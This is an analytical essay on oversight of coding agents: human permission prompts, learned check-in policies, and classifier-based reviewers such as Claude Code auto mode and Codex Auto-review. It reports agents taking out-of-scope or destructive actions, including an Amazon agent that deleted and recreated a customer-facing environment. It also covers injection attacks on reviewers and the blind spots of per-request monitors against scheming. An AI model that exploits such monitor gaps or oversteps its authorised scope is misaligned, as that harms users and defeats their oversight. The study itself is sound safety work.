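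The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since Huang and colleagues recruited through AI-related GitHub projects and only 6% of the people they contacted replied. The 13 developers also thought aloud as they worked and knew that researchers were watching, which could make anyone more careful. That may partly explain why they look more diligent than the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

### An agent that learns when to ask

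With most agents, the user chooses a level of autonomy in the settings. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts the level as it works. They first surveyed 21 programmers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Even so, 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected came up.

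Hedwig keeps two kinds of rule apart. A hard constraint, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", is enforced by the program around the model, whatever the model proposes. Everything else that needs a decision goes to a formula that learns from the developer. It is a logistic regression, which turns 13 features of a proposed action into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃.

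The features *x* include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. After each decision, the program adjusts the weights *w* to bring the score closer to the developer's choice. It becomes less likely to check in about a file after several approvals there and more likely to after a few refusals. The weights carry over to later sessions, and the developer can withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting the rest.

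In the demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 goes ahead silently. An action scoring between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead with a line in the summary, and Hedwig stops for approval only when the score is below 0.20. The formula learns from approvals and refusals, so the score is roughly the chance that the developer would approve. The limits are generous, since an action scoring 0.25 would go ahead unless another rule stopped it, even though the formula estimates that the developer would refuse it three times out of four.

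To test Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, trained it on 20 made-up decisions from each, and ran it on two small tasks with 11 changes in all. A separate AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, asked about two of the four and nothing else. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. This was a single run with no real users, and Shukla and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. It suggests that Hedwig errs towards asking, which is the safer mistake, but it is very weak evidence of how Hedwig would perform with people.

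A deeper problem with learning from approvals is that they may not reflect a developer's judgment. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and some of those approvals are presumably habit. If a tired programmer approves five changes to a file without reading them, Hedwig learns mainly that this programmer approves changes to that file, and it stops asking. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews and whether tests have failed, which should help, but nobody has yet tested how much.

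### Experience is a poor guide to rare harm

After describing what experienced users do, Anthropic advises regulators that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This could well be right, but experienced users' move away from approval prompts supports it only if experience has taught them which actions cause harm, and experience teaches people very little about rare accidents.

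Suppose, for illustration, that full auto-approval leads to one serious accident in every 2,000 sessions. The chance that a user gets through 750 sessions without one is (1 − 1/2,000)^750, or about 69%. Auto-approval would therefore seem safe to most of these experienced users, even though there would be about 500 serious accidents across a million sessions.

Developers who read every line also can't know how many bugs they missed or how many would have done damage. None of these studies measured harm avoided, so they give no grounds for recommending the approach of the nine developers who read everything over that of developers who approve everything automatically. To compare the two approaches, researchers would have to deliberately show people harmful actions and count how many they stop.

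## Permission prompts: an experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people each saw one clearly dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt, and 910 approved it. The company used the result to argue for giving such approvals to a classifier, a model that now checks most of Claude Code's actions by default. The experiment is good evidence that routinely clicking through prompts gives little protection, but weaker evidence about people who see few prompts or have something to lose.

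### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

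The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it only about 5% of the time. The model's block rate did not change with session length.

Automation complacency probably explains some of the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers some support for complacency because it followed the same people over time, though in code review and not at permission prompts. It covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5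 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period. A rising approval rate doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed, so some of them may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failure in Anthropic's experiment. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. They may have expected no danger, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

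### What a person adds to the model

Anthropic also compared the two reviewers command by command. The model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the model allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

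If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the model alone (89.0%) and 76 points more than a person alone.

A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different cases from the first. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the model's, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the model allowed. They refused only 6 (about 5%), so the commands that the model missed were evidently harder for people too. Some may have been less obviously dangerous than the rest, but outsiders can't check because the announcement doesn't list the commands.

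### Prompts, plans and settings in everyday use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is slightly higher than the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. Rates this high are as consistent with perfect review as with careless review, because if only 3% of commands are unwanted, someone who judges every command correctly will approve 97% of them. The field rate is worrying mainly because the experiment shows how people respond to bad commands.

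Anthropic contrasts this with plans, 39% of which users reject, and takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but the figures would differ even if people paid equal attention to both. Most prompts are for harmless commands, such as running the tests, while a plan contains many choices, any of which a user might dislike.

Rejecting a plan is also a milder act than refusing a command. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists "No, keep planning" as the option for declining a plan, and users who choose it can tell Claude what to change. Someone who only wanted to change one file name would choose this option and be counted as rejecting the plan. Many users also asked for the plan, so they were presumably ready to read it. The 39% shows that people have opinions about plans, but researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan to find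 out whether users would notice it.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, covering only a single test command. But 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much, since a Python program can also delete files. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

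The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts, answered by people who had not switched prompts off. Those people are probably more cautious than the average user.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files. Automatic approval, which skips the prompts, played a part in 80 of them. In 31, the user got a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but executes whatever the script contains. We can't tell from these reports how often automatic approval or prompting leads to harm, because people don't file reports about sessions that went well.

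Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked alike.

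Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts without close review.

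### Would developers do better on their own code?

The most natural objection to the experiment is that the testers had no stake in the code. A tester who carelessly approves a destructive command in someone else's test environment loses nothing, and a paid tester probably wants to get on with the task. Developers may well take more care with their own work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

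But higher stakes don't reliably go with more care. The survey by Wu and colleagues included 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they count against the idea that the testers' low catch rate was simply due to having nothing at risk.

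It is also unclear how many of the testers could understand the commands. Anthropic's text calls the participants professional testers, but the note under its chart, which Willison transcribed, calls them developers. Someone who has rarely used a command line may approve a dangerous command because they don't understand it.

Anthropic had a product to promote when it published the result, which appeared in the post announcing that the reviewing model would become the default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, and Anthropic disclosed that its model missed 11% of the commands. But the company chose the commands and conditions, and it published totals without the underlying data. Willison, who has long worried about the security of coding agents, accepts that constant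 permission prompts don't produce safe behaviour. He asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads.

The announcement doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, but the field data suggest a limit. If users refuse 3% of all prompts and nearly all prompts are harmless, they can't be wrongly refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones. People at permission prompts thus seem to refuse few harmless commands because they rarely refuse anything, harmful or not.

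Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently, but three other studies showed people harmful requests and counted how many they stopped. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, and gave 20 of them a conventional prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, every action needed the participant's approval. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the largest set of decisions, 409,000 from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding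 agent's commands against the clock.

| People deciding | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests stopped | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |
| People outside software, asked every time | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% | About 66% | 43% to 59% for three harmless commands |

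People stopped a far larger share of harmful requests in the three other studies, where such requests were common and judging them was the whole task. For Anthropic's testers, prompts interrupted other work and only one was dangerous. The gap was widest for blatant cases, with players of the game stopping 88% of the obviously destructive commands and the testers stopping 13.6% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The players may have known more, and the commands were different, but most programmers can surely recognise a command that wipes a disk if they are looking for one. More likely, people miss dangerous commands at work because they aren't looking for them.

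Harmful calls were rare in the experiment, as they are in real work, which is a reason to take the low figure seriously. Studies in which a third or half of the requests are harmful therefore probably overstate how well human reviewers perform.

None of this measures how well people catch problems when they review each command carefully. In March, Anthropic conceded that for people who do review carefully, switching to the reviewing model is "arguably a regression". The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

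### When a prompt is worth showing

Whether to show a prompt depends on what it is likely to prevent and what it costs. Suppose a tool call is harmful with probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. If the call runs without review, the expected loss is *pL*. A prompt lets a person stop a share *c* of harmful calls, which reduces the expected loss by *pcL*. It also costs something every time. The interruption itself costs *k*, and if the person wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless calls, each at a cost *r*, those refusals add (1 − *p*)*fr* on average. The prompt is worth showing if

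*pcL* > *k* + (1 − *p*)*fr*.

In a hypothetical day's work on a billing service, an agent makes 100 tool calls. Ten are risky, such as changes to the live database, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss. The other 90 are routine, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of the same loss. An interruption takes half a minute, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. A wrongly refused call wastes two minutes, or $2, and happens 3% of the time, which adds about $0.06 and brings the cost of each prompt to about $0.56.

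A routine call has an expected loss of $0.10, so a prompt for it isn't worth showing even to a person who catches every harmful call. A risky call has an expected loss of $10, so a prompt is worth showing if the person catches at least 5.6% of harmful calls.

Now suppose that the catch rate falls as it did in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% for the first 50 prompts to 5% for the next 50. If the agent asks about all 100 calls and the risky ones are spread evenly through the day, the average catch rate is 11%. If it asks only about the ten risky calls, the catch rate might stay at 17%, or it might be 5% because the person has lost the habit of reading prompts:

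| | Ask about all 100 calls | Ask about 10, attention stays high | Ask about 10, attention stays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 11% on average | 17% | 5% |
| Loss prevented on risky calls | $11.00 | $17.00 | $5.00 |
| Loss prevented on routine calls | $0.99 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of the prompts | $56.00 | $5.60 | $5.60 |
| Net result | −$44.01 | +$11.40 | −$0.60 |

Asking about every call is the worst choice. The 90 extra prompts cost about $50 and prevent $1 of loss on routine calls, but they also tire the person, which reduces protection on the risky calls by $6. Asking only about the ten risky calls is much better, but whether it is worth doing depends on how attentive the person is.

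The result also depends on *L*. Suppose a risky call could delete the company's only copy of its invoices, at a cost of $1 million. Even a reviewer who catches only 5% of harmful calls would then prevent $25 of expected loss per prompt, and the prompt would easily be worth showing. But the reviewer would still let 95% of the harmful calls through, so when the possible loss is that large, the company would do better to deny the agent access to the invoices than to rely on a prompt.

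A prompt is less valuable when a model reviews calls first. Testers stopped 143 harmful commands on their own but only 6 that the model had allowed. A prompt after the model's approval would therefore prevent about a twenty-fourth as much loss, though it would interrupt the person just as much. For the risky calls in the example, such a prompt would pay for itself only once the possible loss reached nearly $200,000, not $20,000.

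### Rarer prompts and clearer prompts

Anthropic's experiment did not test whether rarer prompts restore attention. The early-session figure of 17% comes from people at the start of an ordinary stream of prompts, who had no reason to think any one prompt was special. Someone who sees two prompts a day might do much better because each would be unusual, or no better if they assume the system has already dealt with anything serious.

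In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had let the other eight actions through. Both groups judged the same seven actions that went beyond the user's request. The group with fewer prompts approved 46.1% of them, and the other group approved 40.3%. Fewer prompts did not lead people to reject more of these actions, although the difference is small, and 18 prompts in a session of about eleven minutes may not tire anyone. A cut from hundreds of prompts to a handful could have a different effect.

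Giving people control over when they are asked did not make them stricter either. Yan let a third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved two-thirds of them.

A proper test would randomly assign developers to see few or many prompts on the same work, plant the same dangerous command for everyone, and record how often developers refuse safe commands as well as how often they catch the dangerous one. It would need to last days or weeks, since a person who has clicked through thousands of prompts may take a while to change their habits.

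On current evidence, putting better information in the prompt is more promising. People often can't tell from a command what it will do. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both allowed, so even a careful reader who sees only the final request can't know that it breaks the user's rule.

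With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43%. A third group, also shown the user's original instruction and a full history of the agent's actions, approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same information as the third, arranged to show how earlier steps led to the consequence of the requested action, and approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. But median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds in the fourth group, and wrong refusals rose from 8.3% to 14.2%.

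By the rule above, the fourth design can still be worth its extra cost. At $60 an hour and $2 per wrong refusal, it costs about $0.40 more per prompt than the conventional one. For a risky call with an expected loss of $10, raising the catch rate by 4 percentage points would justify that cost, and in the study the design raised it by 31. The gain would presumably be smaller in real work, where far fewer than half of the requests are unsafe. For a routine call, the extra detail would never be worth the cost.

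Information helps only if people read it. Players of the browser game most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The history just above the prompt showed that this script sent a report to an outside server. Wauters found that 65% of players still approved it, even though they were playing a game about spotting threats.

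## Replacing the human approver with a second model

If people approve nearly everything, a company can have another AI model approve actions instead. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. In August, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, and it has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. In Anthropic's experiment, the model stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%, but those commands were plainly dangerous. Reviewing models do much worse when an action is wrong only because of something the user never said.

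### What the second model reviews

The two products differ most in what they let through unreviewed. By default, Codex's sandbox lets the agent read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands without review. The agent has to ask before doing anything else, such as connecting to the network. With Auto-review on, that request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a swap of reviewers, because the first agent gets no new permissions.

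According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode first applies any rules the user has written to allow an action, block it or ask about it. File reads and project edits then go ahead without review, with a few exceptions for protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

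In the billing example, the agent rewrites the slow query by editing a project file, so neither company's reviewer examines the change. Running the tests takes a shell command, which Claude Code would normally send to its classifier and Codex would run in the sandbox without review. Building the index on the live database requires a network connection, so both reviewers would see it, and Anthropic's classifier blocks changes to production databases by default. Either product might therefore prevent the outage. Neither would notice that the new query leaves out some customers, because the reviewers judge whether an action is safe, and somebody else has to judge whether the work is done.

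The reviewers also receive different information. OpenAI's gets the user's messages, the agent's messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and it can look up more. Anthropic's gets the user's messages, most tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes tool outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them, and a separate check scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier may lack the context to identify what a command refers to. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

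### After a refusal

A refusal usually doesn't interrupt the user. Codex and Claude Code both give the agent a reason and tell it to find a safer approach without working around the block. Codex aborts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. In March 2026, an unattended Claude Code run ended when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. Now the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the work.

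People can overrule the reviewer, within limits. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again. In Claude Code, a user can clear most blocks by naming the exact action in a message. For example, "clean up the repo" is too vague to permit a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, so the user has to write something like "force-push this branch". Naming the action doesn't clear a block on sending code or secrets outside the company, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

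Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code used to ask these questions more often than people interrupted it, so switching to auto mode may remove some useful oversight along with the approval prompts.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions, in proportions taken from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

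These numbers measure how much work the reviewer saves people, but not how much harm it prevents, because we don't know how many of the 720 requests were dangerous. OpenAI separately tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 requests even if none were dangerous. Most of the seven refusals could therefore be mistakes, unless the users in OpenAI's test had approved requests they shouldn't have, as Anthropic's testers did.

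Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's real traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic ones. It stopped 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent sent data where it shouldn't, weakened security or did something irreversible. They don't report how many cases there were, and synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. The test also covers only actions that reach the reviewer. For the 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox, protection depends on how well someone has set the sandbox's limits.

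### Anthropic's trade-off between misses and false refusals

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to the second, which reasons before it decides. Anthropic's engineers published the results for both in March:

| | Acceptable actions refused (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
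|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and these rates apply. The first stage alone would stop about nine harmful actions and 850 acceptable ones. Both stages together would stop about eight harmful actions and 40 acceptable ones, so only about one refusal in six would be warranted. Anthropic in effect accepts one more harmful action to avoid some 800 false refusals, which seems reasonable for most work.

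The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took one user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force push, which the request didn't mention. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good.

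### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic then had Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, spend two weeks testing the system by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again. In August, Anthropic reported that the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks it had already seen and could prepare for. A separate set of attacks that Apollo withheld gives better evidence of a general improvement. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

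Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists problems the exercise raised for anyone building such a reviewer, including when it should step in. A reviewer that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of harmless work, while one that waits until the change runs has fewer chances to prevent harm.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But these results are weak evidence about which reviewer is better. Even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so its reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, from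 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

The zero also doesn't mean that no attack works. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes a late-August test in which attacks by the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's answer to such attacks is to isolate the agent at the operating-system level and control its outgoing connections.

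Both companies say their reviewers are no guarantee. OpenAI adds that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, because the reviewer judges only individual requests to leave the sandbox. It recommends also monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic argues that a classifier that ignores the agent's explanations can still stop a model with hidden aims if the action itself breaks a rule. But if each action looks harmless, Anthropic would also rely on monitoring the reasoning.

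### Why the flagged sessions don't settle it

Anthropic's most direct evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

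This doesn't show that auto mode prevented the harm. Auto mode was not yet the default, so people mostly chose it themselves, and they may have chosen it for safer work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do the same, the most dangerous work will happen in manual sessions however good the classifier is.

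The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because longer runs contain more to flag, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The bias could instead hide part of auto mode's advantage. To find out, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

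### When the request doesn't say what is allowed

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates when they tested vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks that deliberately left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Among those that did, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and refused 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since their tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

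In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). No reviewer refused out-of-scope actions significantly more often than acceptable ones. The researchers made Codex seek approval for commands that it would normally run in the sandbox without review, so its figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

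Most of these misses are hard to blame on the reviewers, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but that limit isn't in the request. A human approver who didn't know the rules would have missed these violations too.

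Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. They had the reviewers judge the same actions with and without it:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly refused, original request | Wrongly refused, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
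| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the reviewer judged the same 24 actions again and didn't always decide the same way.)

The sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These results strongly support spending human effort on the request. But the researchers took the scope sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. A programmer has to think of the rules first, which the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest is hard.

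Some of Codex's remaining misses reflect a policy choice. In one run with the scope stated, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons for 15 of those approvals included the action's reversible or limited effect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve an action because the risk is low or because the user has clearly authorised it. It is up to the company whether to accept small, reversible actions outside the user's instructions.

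A second model may also misjudge a command because the text may not reveal what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the reviewer what changed and then keeps or undoes the result. Over 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. The agent safely completed 44.0% of the tasks with auto mode, down from 57.4% with no approval. Both the agent and the classifier used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the study tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. Still, the gain from Caper resembles what Hossain and colleagues found with people, who approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequences. Caper can't undo anything that leaves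 the isolated environment, so it has to cut off or simulate the network.

### What people still decide

The reviewing model needs a description of what the company trusts and forbids. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends describing trusted code hosts, storage and domains in ordinary prose, as if to a new engineer. A company can also add "hard" rules, which apply whatever the user asks, and "soft" rules, which an explicit request can override. If a company writes its own soft rules but omits the word that keeps Anthropic's built-in ones, it loses those built-in rules, including the ones against force pushes and production deployments.

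Claude Code can draft the description of trusted systems from the project and recent commands, but the user has to accept or discard the whole draft. This choice is much like a permission prompt, except that a careless approval affects every later session.

Auto mode's default rules also change. In March, they blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that others build on. Now they allow it, although they still block merging a pull request that no human has approved. A company that wants a person to check every push has to add an "ask" rule, which always produces a prompt, whatever the classifier decides.

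Setting the sandbox's boundary is a separate job from reviewing requests. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox first, by adding narrow exceptions such as one for a single test command.

Nobody seems to have tested how well people judge the few requests that still reach them. With only three requests per 10,000 actions, people have plenty of time to think about each one, and each comes with a reason for the refusal. But if most refusals are wrong, as the calculation from Anthropic's rates suggests, people may learn to overrule the reviewer automatically.

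Some users still approve high-stakes actions themselves. Kunsman checks every tool call by hand when he works on production systems because "you're still responsible for what happens." Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so they may not be typical. For the billing service, a similar policy would be an "ask" rule for commands that change the live database. The programmer would see one prompt, for the index build, but would still have to recognise the danger.

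## Amazon's outages and the reported rule on senior sign-off

A company can require two people to approve work instead of relying on one. Amazon did this for some work after an outage in December 2025 that involved its own coding agent. In March 2026, after a week of failures on Amazon's retail site, the Financial Times reported a broader rule that would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing it. The rule would probably have done little to prevent the largest of those failures, and it would quickly use up the senior engineers' time.

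### The December outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. The Financial Times reported on the December outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

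Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

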